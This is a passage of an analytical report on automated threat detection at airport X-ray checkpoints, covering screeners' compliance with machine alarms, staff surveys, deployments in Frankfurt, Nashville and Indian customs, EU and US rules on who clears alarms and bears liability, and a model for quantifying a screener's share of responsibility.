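Under automatic referral, screeners can no longer dismiss false alarms, which they often do correctly. In the 2022 experiment, they correctly dismissed about nine out of ten. In the 2025 experiment, the joint false alarm rate of screener and machine stayed at or below the machine's own. It also did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the machine marked 32 harmless bags for one group and none for another. The researchers had not expected this. With automatic referral, staff would have to search all 32 bags, including any in which the screener could plainly see what caused the alarm.

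A narrower rule might keep some of this benefit. Screeners could dismiss an alarm only when they recognised the marked object and knew it was harmless, and would have to refer everything else. This would address the main problem seen in the 2020 experiment, where screeners dismissed many true alarms on material they found hard to recognise. These experiments did not test such a rule, and it would not help when a screener was wrongly sure that an object was harmless.

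Automatic referral also moves the difficult judgement to the person at the search table, who can open the bag and test it and so has much better evidence than an X-ray image. But in a joint hit rate, a bomb counts as detected once the screener or the detection system has flagged its bag, even if the search would miss it. Searchers who open one harmless bag after another may become less careful, just as screeners may start to ignore alarms. Automatic referral would then improve detection less than the experiments suggest. It also affects who is accountable for a needless search, since the screener no longer decides on it.

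Despite these objections, the case for automatic referral of explosives alarms is strong where the machine's false alarm rate is about 5% and the airport has enough search staff. The evidence that screeners dismiss true alarms on difficult explosives is more solid than the evidence on misplaced alarms, and missing a bomb is far more serious than searching a harmless bag. With a false alarm rate of 20%, queues could be too long for the rule to be practical.

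The advice comes from researchers with a commercial connection to screening. Adrian Schwaninger, who co-wrote the 2018 and 2025 papers, chairs CASRA, which develops X-Ray Tutor, a training and testing program for screeners. The 2025 experiment ran on this software, and the newsletter that reports its results also contains interviews with customers. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded the experiment, and its authors declared no conflict of interest.

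This connection would not obviously favour automatic referral. Automatic referral makes an airport less dependent on screeners' skill in judging explosives alarms, although they would still need training to find guns, knives and unmarked bombs. Advice to inspect the whole image would suit a training business better. The experiments on both problems come from the same small group, which is a more practical concern. Hotes and Fischer provide a separate check on the queues, but they too took their lowest alarm rate from Sterchi and Schwaninger's figures, and they based their highest partly on their own observations.

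## Workplace evidence from staff surveys and systems in use

In the experiments, each screener decided alone and no passengers were waiting. At work, screeners can ask a colleague, the queue has to keep moving, and the employer may hope to manage with fewer staff. Surveys and reports from airports and customs services cover some of these conditions but contain little direct evidence on whether screeners accept automated detection. The main survey predates airports' use of AI to look for guns and knives, and most of the recent accounts come from organisations that sell or operate the software.

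### Trust in technology and bending the rules

In *Trusting technology*, Kirschenbaum, Mariani and colleagues (2012) used a survey at eight European airports to study how employees' trust in security technology relates to whether they follow security rules. The survey was part of BEMOSA, a European research project on how airport staff make security decisions. The BEMOSA team collected 518 staff questionnaires, held nearly 700 interviews and observed people at work, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects.

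Employees' trust in the technology took two forms. Those who had "complete trust" in it tended to follow the rules, while those who saw it as "the best means to catch offenders" were more willing to bend them to suit the situation. People who value technology for its results may value rules the same way, and depart from them when they expect a better result.

However, trust may not be the cause. Kirschenbaum and colleagues found that each group's decisions tended to reflect its commitment to the organisation's guidelines and the organisation's attitude to security. Employees may follow the rules and speak well of the equipment out of loyalty, which is hard to distinguish from trust in a survey.

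Following rules is also different from complying with alarms. On-screen alarm resolution lets screeners dismiss alarms, so two screeners who follow the rules equally well could comply with very different shares of alarms.

CORDIS reports that up to 40% of staff in the BEMOSA survey bent, broke, ignored or went against rules. This matters most for automatic referral, which works only if staff obey it. BEMOSA does not show how often this happened with X-ray alarms, but when the searcher is busy and the queue is long, staff may be tempted to let through a marked bag that looks harmless. An airport that introduces automatic referral should check that marked bags reach the search table. According to CORDIS, not all rule-bending was a fault, because some procedures did not fit the situation and staff had to improvise.

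BEMOSA questioned many kinds of airport employee, and screeners may differ from the rest. According to CORDIS, security staff differed only slightly from their colleagues in their reliance on procedures. But The Jerusalem Post's *Study* reported early results in which 58% of security workers said they alerted others when they saw something suspicious, compared with 23.6% of airport employees. Just over half of employees trusted the effectiveness of the security technology. Only a third said they had been trained to spot threats, according to Security Management's *Study* (2011), so many were probably judging equipment they had never learned to use.

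Staff also regarded three quarters of potential security incidents of all kinds as false alarms. They may well have been right, just as a screener is usually right to think a machine's alarm is false.

In BEMOSA, staff made most security decisions in groups, which may be the project's most useful finding for automated detection. CORDIS reports that group decisions were more likely to follow the rules, although staff who got their security information through informal networks followed the rules less. A screener who is unsure about a red frame may ask a colleague, who might recognise the object and prevent a needless search. But two screeners who both think the machine is usually wrong could encourage each other to dismiss a true alarm. Experiments in which each screener works alone cannot show which happens more often.

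### Workload and jobs

Employers often present automated detection as relief from tiring work. In April 2024 David Pekoske, then head of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), told a congressional committee that constantly reviewing images could be very fatiguing. CDO Magazine's *TSA to Use AI to Detect Prohibited Items at US Airports* quotes him as expecting summer days with 3.1 million passengers and well over 6 million images. Government Executive's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers’ luggage* (2024) reports his prediction that officers will see fewer images and concentrate more on those the machine has marked.

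The first prediction is plausible if officers see images only after an alarm. With a false alarm rate of 5%, they would view about 300,000 of those 6 million images. The second prediction is less certain, because almost all the marked images would still be harmless, and officers might become less attentive to alarms as a result.

With on-screen alarm resolution, the software may make the search easier, but it does not reduce the number of images.

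Employers can also use the time saved to process more bags or employ fewer people. Lufthansa Group (2023) argued that automatic detection would let fewer employees check more passengers and their luggage, easing a staff shortage. In WCO News' *Dossier*, a customs administration says it joined a project on automated image analysis to carry out more X-ray inspections. Its officers might then have at least as much work per shift as before, even if each image took less work.

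The US government describes the purpose differently. ICAO's *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026), which the United States presented to a regional meeting of aviation officials, says that staff should use AI to support their expertise, not replace it, and that TSA is training employees to work with AI. These policy statements do not show how officers regard the software.

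The American Federation of Government Employees, the largest US screeners' union, represents 47,000 TSA officers and spent much of 2026 on other disputes. In July it said that Gold+, a plan to expand private screening, threatened its members' jobs and public safety. Reason's *Airports Are Opting for Private Security Over the TSA* (2026) suggested that jobs were the main concern, because TSA would not have set minimum staffing levels for the contractors. Reason is a libertarian magazine and was sympathetic to the plan.

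Gold+ would also have let private companies buy, operate and maintain the screening equipment, according to AFAR's *TSA's Plan to Privatize Security Was Quietly Canceled*. The union sued for records of how TSA had developed the plan, and TSA dropped the plan on 24 August. Scripps News' *TSA not allowed to sit down while checking boarding passes and IDs* (2026) reported another dispute, in which the union objected when TSA removed the chairs of officers who check documents. Neither dispute was about whether officers should accept a machine's alarms.

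A union that wants to protect jobs would have different reasons to support or oppose each arrangement. On-screen alarm resolution and automatic referral both keep a screener looking at every image, and automatic referral may also require more searchers. Under image on alarm only, screeners no longer see most images, so this arrangement is the greatest threat to their jobs. Screeners might therefore oppose it even if they thought the software was accurate, and an employer who attributed that opposition to distrust would misunderstand it.

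### Customs officers and cargo

Customs officers use X-ray images to look for smuggled goods as well as weapons. Customs slides published by ALERT, a research centre at Northeastern University in Boston, list what officers want software to recognise, including the 300 most common goods in containers and pills in parcels. Many goods are illegal only if the importer has not declared them properly, so the software may correctly identify an object in a legal shipment. The officer therefore has to compare the image with the paperwork.

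Sterchi and Visser (2017), in *Assisted Target Recognition for X-ray Cargo Scanning*, tested target recognition aids with 46 Dutch and 21 Swiss customs employees. One group used the aids and trained with them, another trained without them, and a control group had neither. Training consisted of two 15-minute sessions a week for four months, and everyone took a test before and after the four months. Three of the aids searched for cigarettes, weapons or drugs in the freight, and a fourth searched for anything unusual in the structure of the container.

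The software was still under development, so experts placed the alarms by hand. Each simulated aid marked 75% of its targets and raised false alarms on 25% of harmless images. A quarter of the images contained illicit goods, so half of the alarms were true. If only one container in 100 held such goods, about 3% of the alarms would be true.

Officers found more illicit goods with the first three aids, and their own false alarm rate did not change. The gain was about the same before and after four months of training. It was larger for guns than for cigarettes or drugs, perhaps because the guns were small and easy to overlook. All the images came from the Netherlands, so the Dutch and Swiss results need separate analysis. That leaves roughly 15 Dutch and 7 Swiss participants in each group, if the groups were of similar size.

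Officers who used the fourth aid found more goods hidden in the container's structure but missed more in the freight. Sterchi and Visser suggest that the aid drew their attention towards the structure. Airport screeners missed more knives after a misplaced alarm, perhaps for a similar reason.

This result also shows a weakness of asking staff whether an aid helps. Officers see the goods that a frame marked but usually don't learn about the goods they missed. They could therefore sincerely recommend an aid that improved their detection in one kind of hiding place and worsened it in another. Sterchi and Visser measured detection and did not report whether the officers liked the aids.

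*Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution* (Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar, 2026), by three officials of India's customs board, describes a system in regular use. Officers examine an image while they receive the software's results, then classify it as suspicious or not. The officials write that regular discussions with officers in the field build confidence in the software and help to improve it. These discussions go further than the written explanations that failed to raise trust in the experiments, because they let officers influence the system. But the claim comes from the officials responsible for the software, and they give no survey results.

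Utpat and colleagues also report a higher "hit rate", meaning the share of the software's predictions that led to the discovery of an irregularity. This measure is close to positive predictive value. India scans only the consignments that a risk assessment selects, so better selection can raise the hit rate without any improvement in the software. For a machine like the ones Sterchi and Visser simulated, the share of alarms that are true would rise from 3% to 25% if better selection raised the share of containers with illicit goods from 1% to 10%. Utpat and colleagues do not give the figures needed to separate the effect of better selection from that of better software.

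They also suggest that the software could learn continuously from officers' feedback, an approach the vendors in CASRA's survey of airport systems had ruled out. If an officer dismissed a true alarm and nobody opened the container, the software might learn to treat the same goods as harmless.

In an interview with CASRA, a manager at Chilean Customs said that officers had some reservations about simulator training at first but accepted it as they became familiar with it. A manager at Australia's agriculture department told CASRA that officers were asked to comment on every training image during a three-month trial. Both agencies are customers for CASRA's training software, and the interviews do not cover machine alarms. At most, they are a reason to wait before judging whether staff accept a new system, since first reactions can change.

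### Frankfurt's prohibited-item software

Frankfurt Airport has one of the largest known deployments of prohibited-item detection software. Fraport, the airport's operator, announced in *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* that the software was in regular use on more than 50 CT scanners across all terminals. Passenger Terminal Today dates the announcement to 22 January 2026. Security staff make the final decision about items the software marks.

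Fraport says the software helps staff check more precisely and efficiently, but its announcement gives no supporting figures, such as the software's hit rate and false alarm rate, how often screeners overrule it, or how many bags go to secondary search. The announcement also includes no comments from screeners.

Some of these data probably exist. Fraport and the German Federal Police tested the system for several months before Germany certified it, and the head of the Federal Police at the airport said the tests had produced valuable results from live operation. An airport has good reason to keep a hit rate secret, because an attacker could use it to estimate the chance of getting through. Publishing the change in the number of searches, the average time per image or the results of a staff survey would help an attacker much less.

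Comparing searches before and after the software was introduced could mislead. Fraport has invested about €50 million in new lanes and CT scanners since it took over responsibility for the checks, and better images can reduce searches on their own. A fairer test would compare the same kind of scanner with the software on and off, on days or lanes chosen at random.

The deployment shows that a large airport and its regulator consider the software good enough for daily use, and that checkpoints can operate with it. It does not show that screeners follow the alarms, because Fraport's announcement would be accurate even if they ignored almost all of them.

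### Image on alarm only in Nashville

The US trials go further by testing whether screeners need to see every image. In June 2026 the software company SeeTrue (2026) announced that TSA and a government laboratory had demonstrated its image-on-alarm-only system at Nashville International Airport. The system worked with a CT scanner as part of screening passengers' belongings. SeeTrue had agreed to a government evaluation in 2023, and SeeTrue (2024) reports an earlier demonstration of its software in Las Vegas.

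SeeTrue's announcement contains no results. It omits how long the trial lasted, how many bags went through without anyone seeing their images, what officers thought of the arrangement, and whether a second officer checked the hidden images. Without such a check, the trial could measure the effect on speed and workload but could hardly count the threats the software missed.

In July, SeeTrue (2026) announced that its software was the first AI product TSA had certified for use with a particular model of CT scanner. Several US airports had installed it in lanes for pre-approved travellers before the football World Cup. SeeTrue says in the announcement that the software shows its results to the scanner's operator, but does not mention image on alarm only. The certification is therefore not evidence that TSA has approved hiding images from officers.

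Many officers could eventually be affected. TSA had 1,162 CT scanners at 296 airports in July 2026, according to AFAR's *TSA's New Security Scanners Could Mean Stricter Carry-On Size Limits*.

TSA's own publications add little about officers' behaviour. In a report to Congress on its technology trials between October 2022 and September 2023, TSA (2025) describes software called Project Dartmouth, which highlights areas of CT images and is meant to reduce officers' mental load. The trial helped TSA define requirements for future purchases. The report values the trial at $120,000, the amount TSA saved because the company supplied the technology. TSA does not report whether officers found more prohibited items or felt less tired.

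The law requires this annual report to cover how effective the projects are, but TSA mostly measures trials by how many it has completed and what they led to. Of 55 demonstrations of all kinds of technology since 2016, eight led to a purchase and 22 needed more research. TSA put another 13 aside, for reasons that could include poor performance or equipment that was not ready for use. These totals do not show whether officers' reactions to any detection software influenced a decision.

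An earlier US study of a prohibited-item algorithm in Las Vegas had similar aims. American Security Today's *S&T Funded Weapons-Detection Algorithm Studied at LV Intl Airport* reports that the algorithm could reduce officer intervention and secondary searches. Both predictions could be tested, and the share of bags searched would be one of the easiest figures to publish.

The accounts of systems in use can be compared on what they disclose:

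| Account | Who sees the images | Results given |
|---|---|---|
| Fraport, Frankfurt | Staff, who make the final decision | No figures on detection or searches |
| SeeTrue, Nashville | Officers see images only after an alarm | None |
| TSA, Project Dartmouth | Officers, with areas of interest highlighted | Requirements for future purchases and $120,000 in avoided costs |
| Utpat and colleagues, India | Officers, alongside the software's results | A larger share of successful predictions, without figures |

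None of the four accounts gives the share of alarms that staff overruled or says whether anyone switched off an aid.

Even complete records of alarms and searches would leave out most missed threats, the most important errors, because usually nobody finds out that a cleared bag contained a threat. Airports therefore need tests with known threats, and threat image projection already provides many.

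### What projected threats teach screeners

Threat image projection also affects what screeners learn about the machine. Real threats are so rare that most of the true alarms a screener sees may be for projected threats.

This depends on whether projected threats appear with machine alarms in live use, which neither Fraport nor SeeTrue says. The real bag contains no bomb, so a projected bomb will be framed only if the detection software analyses the combined image or the projection system adds the frame itself.

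Suppose a checkpoint screens 10,000 bags, projects threats into 200 of them and uses the example machine with a 75% hit rate and a 7% false alarm rate. Leaving aside real threats and covert tests, screeners would have one of three experiences:

| Alarms on projected threats | Alarms that are true | Bags without an alarm that show a threat |
|---|---|---|
| As often as on real threats | 18% | about 1 in 180 |
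| Never | 0% | 1 in 50 |
| Always | 23% | 0 |

If projected threats never carry an alarm, every alarm a screener sees is false. Some alarm frames will appear by chance on bags with a projected threat, but they will mark something else. A screener who learns from this experience will start ignoring the machine, however well it detects real explosives. The testing system would then cause a cry-wolf effect.

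If projected threats are always marked with an alarm frame, screeners learn to treat bags without a frame as safe. They may then search those bags less carefully and make more omission errors when the machine misses a real threat. Screeners would get an accurate idea of how often the machine is right only if alarms marked projected threats at the machine's real hit rate.

Missing frames could also show screeners that an image is a test, as visible flaws in projected images may already do. If the software marks nearly every real gun, a gun without a frame is probably a projection. Covert tests avoid this problem because the machine scans a real object, but they are harder to carry out in large numbers.

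Image on alarm only makes measurement even harder because screeners cannot respond to projected threats in images that the system hides. At the 2.9% projection rate that Buser and colleagues reported, a screener has to view about 3,450 images to see the 100 projected threats needed for a fair score. If the screener sees only 5% of images and the projection rate stays the same, about 69,000 bags have to pass through the system to reach that number. An airport could have one screener serve several lanes or project threats more often, but more frequent projections would make threats seem more common than they are.

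If an airport added realistic alarms to projected threats, it could compare how often each screener reports marked and unmarked threats, and check whether compliance falls after a run of false alarms. The announcements leave out this information. The airport could also use these records to check whether a new version of the software had changed screeners' behaviour, without relying on what screeners say about the machine.

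## Laws and procedures on who decides and who answers for errors

Records of alarms and decisions can show who cleared a bag. Whether that person was allowed to clear it depends on the law, the kind of alarm and, in the European Union, when the airport installed the scanner.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2008) contains the EU's basic rules and requires each member state to have a national security programme that assigns responsibility for carrying them out. Airports, and the companies that the national programme makes responsible for security, must write their own programmes and check their own work. The European Commission's detailed rules of 2015 cover checkpoint procedures.

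Part of the law is secret. Commission decision C(2015) 8005 contains further screening rules and the technical standards for equipment, and the EU classifies such measures if they include sensitive security information. National authorities share their programmes only with organisations that need to know them. Screeners may therefore have to follow instructions that outsiders cannot read, and an airport's actual procedure may be stricter than the published rules.

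### When a screener may clear an alarm

The published rules for cabin baggage distinguish between alarms as follows:

| Alarm | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Explosives alarm, scanner installed on or after 1 July 2023 | Staff screen the bag again by an additional method |
| Explosives alarm, older scanner without prohibited-item software | The screener may clear it on the screen, but staff must use an additional method if it is unclear what the object is |
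| Explosives alarm, older scanner with prohibited-item software | Staff screen the bag again by an additional method |
| Alarm from prohibited-item software | The screener resolves it to their own satisfaction |

An airport that adds prohibited-item software to an old scanner can therefore no longer let screeners clear explosives alarms on the screen. If the scanner has a false alarm rate of 20%, explosives alarms alone would send one bag in five for a further check. This gives airports with older scanners a reason not to buy the software, or to replace the scanner first.

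The rule for older scanners without the software resembles the narrower form of on-screen alarm resolution, in which screeners dismiss an alarm only if they recognise the marked object. The Swiss experiments did not test this form. A screener who cleared a marked object without knowing what it was would break the rule for older scanners, but one who was wrongly sure of having recognised it might not.

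Screeners must resolve the remaining alarms to their satisfaction "so as to reasonably ensure" that no prohibited article gets through. This wording combines the screener's own opinion with an outside standard, so a careless screener could be satisfied and still fall short of what is reasonable. But the rule does not require screeners to catch every threat, so a missed one does not prove that the screener broke it.

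Under EU law, a screener must view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine. If the airport uses an explosives detection system, either a screener must view the image or prohibited-item software must analyse it. The law therefore permits "image on alarm only" for cabin baggage, which means that screeners see an image only when the system raises an alarm. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (European Commission, 2026) amended other parts of the detailed rules but left these provisions unchanged.

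The published rules for checked baggage do not explain how to resolve an alarm, and they refer to the secret decision for further provisions. They do require staff to reject or rescreen a bag if the screener cannot tell whether it contains a prohibited article.

### Approving the software and certifying the screener

Since the European Commission's 2023 amendment, airports may install software that detects prohibited items only if it has an "EU Stamp" or is officially awaiting one. There are three performance standards, but the hit rates and false alarm rates they require are not public.

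The approvals are narrow. ECAC's July 2026 list of evaluated products limits SeeTrue's approval to version 41.11.0 of the software, two related scanner models, three types of tray and a document describing how staff should use the system. After a missed threat, an investigator would want to know whether the airport was using the approved version in the approved way. If the airport had installed a different version without approval, it would bear much more responsibility than the screener.

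After equipment is approved, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) requires an acceptance test of each machine at the site, then routine tests often enough to reveal a fault or a loss of detection ability reasonably promptly.

The same regulation tightened the certification of screeners from 1 January 2026. New screeners have to pass a test or interview on theory, a practical test and a standardised image test. To renew their certification, they take the theory and image tests again, and the authority either evaluates their work or gives them another practical test. Screeners who do not pass within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, lose the right to do the job.

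The image test must include images of varying difficulty and every relevant category of prohibited article, but the regulation does not expressly require any image to carry a machine's alarm. One country could include true, false and misplaced alarms, while another might certify screeners without checking in the image test whether they can tell a true alarm from a false one. The experiments suggest that this is a gap, because certified screeners still dismissed many true alarms.

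### The AI Act and human oversight

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them. Under Article 14, those overseeing a system should be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. Screeners face these same issues with automated detection, but the article does not apply directly to aviation security equipment.

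The reason is in Annex I of the Act, which lists EU product laws in two sections. High-risk systems under Section A laws must meet the Act's requirements directly, but Regulation 300/2008 is in Section B. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that only a few of the Act's provisions, not including Article 14, apply to high-risk systems under Section B laws. Article 14 also would not apply to a screening system that did not count as high-risk.

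The Act instead affects this equipment through rules that the Commission adopts. According to the European Commission's *Article 102*, the Act adds a clause to Regulation 300/2008. The clause requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when it adopts rules on the approval and use of security equipment that contains AI. The clause took effect on 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 102*.

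This duty falls on the Commission, not on airports or manufacturers, and "taking into account" a requirement may mean adapting it. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, corresponding requirements are expected to enter the sectoral laws "in due course". The Omnibus postpones the main duties for high-risk systems in Annex I products to 2 August 2028. Those duties do not apply directly to products covered by Section B, so that date is not a deadline for new rules on baggage screening.

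The clause also covers only the requirements for the system itself. The AI Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 102 does not require the Commission to consider the section containing that duty. Aviation law already requires trained screeners and a supervisor responsible for the quality of their work, but a screener could not use the AI Act to demand more authority over the software.

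If the Commission adopted a rule like Article 14, it would fit some arrangements better than others. Under automatic referral, the screener cannot override an alarm, but a person at the search table still decides whether to clear the bag. With image on alarm only, nobody looks at most of the bags that pass. The Commission would have to decide whether people could satisfy the rule by monitoring the system as a whole, for example by checking a sample of the hidden images.

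### Rules in the United States

Most US airport screeners are federal employees of TSA, and some work for private companies under contract to it. Federal regulations protect TSA's screening procedures from disclosure as "sensitive security information", so the full instructions for a screener who sees an alarm on a cabin bag are not public. The same regulations cover screeners' test scores and data on equipment performance.

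More information is public about checked bags. Under TSA's design standards for baggage systems, a machine scans the bag, an officer examines the image if there is an alarm, and staff search the bag if the officer cannot clear the alarm. A US officer may therefore dismiss an explosives alarm on a checked bag from the image alone, which a European screener may not do for a cabin bag in a new scanner.

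TSA tests and certifies detection software before officers use it. Certification shows that a product met the agency's secret detection standard, but it does not protect the seller from lawsuits.

Sellers can obtain that protection separately under the SAFETY Act of 2002, which Congress passed so that fear of lawsuits would not keep companies from selling anti-terrorism technology. The Department of Homeland Security can give a product one of two levels of protection. "Designation" limits the seller's liability to an amount of insurance that the department sets, rules out punitive damages and sends claims to federal court. "Certification" under this Act, which is different from TSA certification, adds a presumption that the seller has the defence available to government contractors. A claimant can defeat the presumption by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when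 it gave the department information about the product.

The protection applies to claims that arise from an act of terrorism. It could cover claims over a bomb that approved software missed, but not a passenger's complaint about a needless search. The department interprets the Act as allowing claims only against the seller, so an airport that bought the product would be protected too.

People harmed by a federal screener's negligence generally have to sue the United States, not the screener, under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The government is not liable under the Act for decisions that involve policy choices. TSA's choice of software or alarm threshold would probably fall under this exception, while an officer's failure to follow a fixed procedure might not. Federal law also protects airport operators from damages claims over negligence by TSA's screeners or its contractors.

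### A marked threat that the screener cleared

Suppose the software marks a bomb, the screener clears the bag, and someone discovers the mistake. In the EU, an investigator would start with the type of alarm. If the scanner was new, the screener had no right to clear an explosives alarm, however harmless the object looked, and would have broken the rule even if the bag had been harmless. If the scanner was an older one without prohibited-item software, the case would depend on whether the screener knew what the object was. A stored image would show what was on the screen, but not how sure the screener was.

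Under the 2025 regulation, screeners lose their right to work if they fail to renew their certification. Missing one threat does not automatically end that right, but it could count in the evaluation of their work. The employer could also order retraining, give a warning or dismiss the screener, depending on national employment law and the contract. Deliberately bypassing automatic referral would justify a harsher response than an honest mistake about an object the screener was allowed to judge.

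The employer and the airport answer to the national authority. Regulation 300/2008 describes the steps the authority can take, from written advice through a formal warning and an enforcement notice to sanctions and legal proceedings. The authority can skip steps if the failure is serious or keeps happening. The regulation leaves penalties to national law, so whether an individual screener can be fined depends on the country. The regulation does not rule this out, because its definition of an "entity" is broad enough to include a person.

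A dismissed alarm may have more to do with the workplace than with the screener. If half of trained screeners would have dismissed the same alarm, punishing the one at the screen would do little to prevent another miss. The case against the employer would be stronger if it had records of staff often dismissing true alarms and had done nothing.

The manufacturer has the best defence here, because its machine found the bomb. A claimant could argue that the software raised so many false alarms, or explained them so poorly, that screeners were bound to ignore some true ones. The experiments give this argument some support, but approval of the machine and a clear instruction to search every marked bag would both count against it. The state must make sure someone corrects the security failure promptly. National law determines whether it also owes victims compensation.

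At the time of the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines were responsible for checkpoint screening and hired private companies to do it. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, found that a hijacker at Dulles airport had set off two metal detectors. A screener checked him with a hand-held detector and let him through without establishing what had caused the alarms. Families sued airlines and security companies. In 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss negligence claims against them, but the wrongful-death cases ended in settlements, so no trial decided whether the screening had been at fault.

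That case involved a metal detector, not X-ray software, but it shows that claimants may sue the companies responsible for screening rather than the person who cleared the alarm. If a TSA officer cleared the alarm today, the government would be the main defendant, and the officer would be more likely to face retraining or discipline. US law requires an annual evaluation of every screener, and those who do not meet the standard cannot stay in the job.

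### A threat that nobody noticed

If both the machine and the screener miss a threat, the screener may still have followed every published rule, since someone who looks carefully and sees nothing suspicious has no reason to reject the bag. The employer might find fault only if the threat was easy to see, or if the screener barely looked at the image or had missed many other threats.

Working conditions could shift responsibility to the employer. If the screener had reviewed images without a break for much longer than the normal 20-minute limit, or had not received the required training, the employer or airport might have broken the rules even though the screener had not.

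If the software misses a threat under image on alarm only, the screener never sees the image of the bag and could not reasonably answer for the miss. The airport chose the arrangement, the authorities allowed it and the manufacturer supplied the software. The investigation would examine whether the airport used an approved version of the software, followed the approved procedure and carried out the routine tests.

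A miss does not in itself show that the machine was defective, because even a system that works as intended misses some threats. A claimant would have a better case if tests showed that the machine had become less sensitive, or if the manufacturer had hidden a known weakness from its customers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. It lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving negligence, but they must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The secrecy of the detection standards could make this difficult, although courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence.

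In the United States, the SAFETY Act could limit such a claim after a terrorist attack if the software had the Department of Homeland Security's protection. The limit would not apply to a claim over a kitchen knife that a passenger carried through by mistake.

Investigators never learn of most missed threats, so preventing misses depends partly on staff who report weaknesses. Regulation 300/2008 counts the discovery of a vulnerability as a "security occurrence" and requires each state to have a confidential, voluntary reporting system. A screener who notices that the software often fails to mark a certain kind of knife could report this before anyone is hurt. Staff are more likely to report such problems if they don't expect to be punished for knives they missed themselves.

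### A needless search

In Europe, the law requires a further check when a new explosives detection system raises an alarm, so a false alarm leads to a needless search. The screener did not decide to search the bag and is not responsible for it. Even when the screener was the one who suspected the bag, a search that finds nothing may still have been correct, because a screener who is unsure must not clear the bag.

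The published rules for cabin baggage set no limit on how many harmless bags a screener may send to secondary search. An employer could retrain a screener who sends far more than their colleagues, but punishing screeners for individual searches would encourage them to clear bags when in doubt. Screeners face more legal risk from clearing a bag than from sending it to search, but a long queue puts pressure on them to clear more bags. This conflict may help explain why airport staff sometimes bend the rules.

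False alarms usually affect the airport first, by taking up staff time and slowing the lanes. Member states can decide how to divide security costs among the state, airports, airlines and passengers. An airport could try to recover money from the manufacturer if the software raised more false alarms than the contract allowed, but the approval itself does not entitle the airport to compensation.

Passengers may have a claim if a delay at security makes them miss a flight. In 2022 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt ordered the German federal government, which was then responsible for the checks, to compensate passengers who had missed their flight after a long wait. The decision concerned how the checkpoint was organised, not a false alarm. Fraport has since taken over running the checks in Frankfurt, so it is less clear who would have to pay in a similar case today.

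How staff carry out a search can matter more in court than whether it was necessary. In 2006 Nadine Pellegrino objected to how TSA officers at Philadelphia airport were searching her and her belongings. The officers accused her of assault, and she was arrested but not convicted. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled in *Pellegrino v. TSA* that screeners count as "investigative or law enforcement officers" under the Federal Tort Claims Act, so she could sue the government for wrongs such as false arrest and malicious prosecution. A search that finds nothing, or a machine's false alarm, would not by itself give a passenger such a claim.

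## Research on dividing responsibility between operator and machine

Laws determine who may clear a bag and who may have to pay compensation, but not how much a screener contributed to a decision made with a machine. Engineers have tried to calculate that contribution, while philosophers and psychologists have studied when a person deserves blame for the result and whom people actually blame.

### The screener's share of a decision

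*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) defines a person's causal responsibility as the share of the outcome that the machine's output cannot explain. A screener's share is 0 if a colleague who sees only the alarms can always predict which bags the screener will send to secondary search, and 1 if the alarms don't help the colleague predict this at all.

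The model measures uncertainty as entropy, H. For a decision with several possible outcomes, each with a probability p:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when two outcomes are equally likely. The screener's share is then:

share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome (search or clearance) and Y is the machine's output (alarm or no alarm). H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known.

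Suppose the machine raises an alarm on 10% of bags. A screener who sends exactly those bags to secondary search has a 0 share of the responsibility, because the alarm determines every decision. Another screener sends half of the bags with an alarm and 5% of the rest to secondary search, or 9.5% of all bags. The overall uncertainty about this screener's decision, H(Z), is then 0.453. The uncertainty is 1 for a bag with an alarm, since the chances are even, and 0.286 for a bag without one. The weighted average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.286, or 0.358, and dividing this by 0.453 gives a share of 0.79.

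The same formula shows how the share depends on the arrangement, even if the screener judges images in the same way:

| | Bags searched | Total uncertainty | Uncertainty left once the machine's output is known | Screener's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener always follows the machine | 10% | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| On-screen alarm resolution | 9.5% | 0.453 | 0.358 | 0.79 |
| Automatic referral | 14.5% | 0.597 | 0.258 | 0.43 |
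| Image on alarm only | 5% | 0.286 | 0.100 | 0.35 |

Automatic referral removes the screener's decisions about marked bags, while image-on-alarm-only screening removes those about unmarked bags. In this example, each roughly halves the screener's share of responsibility.

Douer and Meyer also calculate an ideal user's share of responsibility, meaning the share of someone who gives the machine's output the optimal weight. This share is larger when the person's d′ is higher and smaller when the machine's is higher. In their main example, where 20% of cases are targets, a person whose d′ is less than half the machine's has a share below 20%. An ideal screener might therefore contribute a lot to decisions about guns but little to decisions about explosive material, which is much harder to recognise.

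These predictions assume that the person and the machine observe unrelated properties of the object and that their abilities stay constant. At a checkpoint, screeners and detection software work from the same X-rays, and screeners may tire, so the predictions are less precise there than the formula suggests.

### Why the share is not a measure of blame

The formula does not measure whether the decisions are correct. A screener who ignored the machine and picked bags to search at random would have a share of 1. A screener who cleared every marked bag and searched every unmarked one would have a share of 0, the same as one who always followed the machine, because in both cases the alarms would predict every decision.

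In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, certified screeners almost entirely determined which images they reported, yet they found fewer bombs than the machine would have found alone. With images of guns and knives excluded, their reporting rates imply a share of responsibility of about 0.97 for devices in trays and 0.91 for devices in bags. This share is an average over all images, most of which were harmless and unmarked, so it hardly reflects how alarms influenced the screeners on the few images with a bomb.

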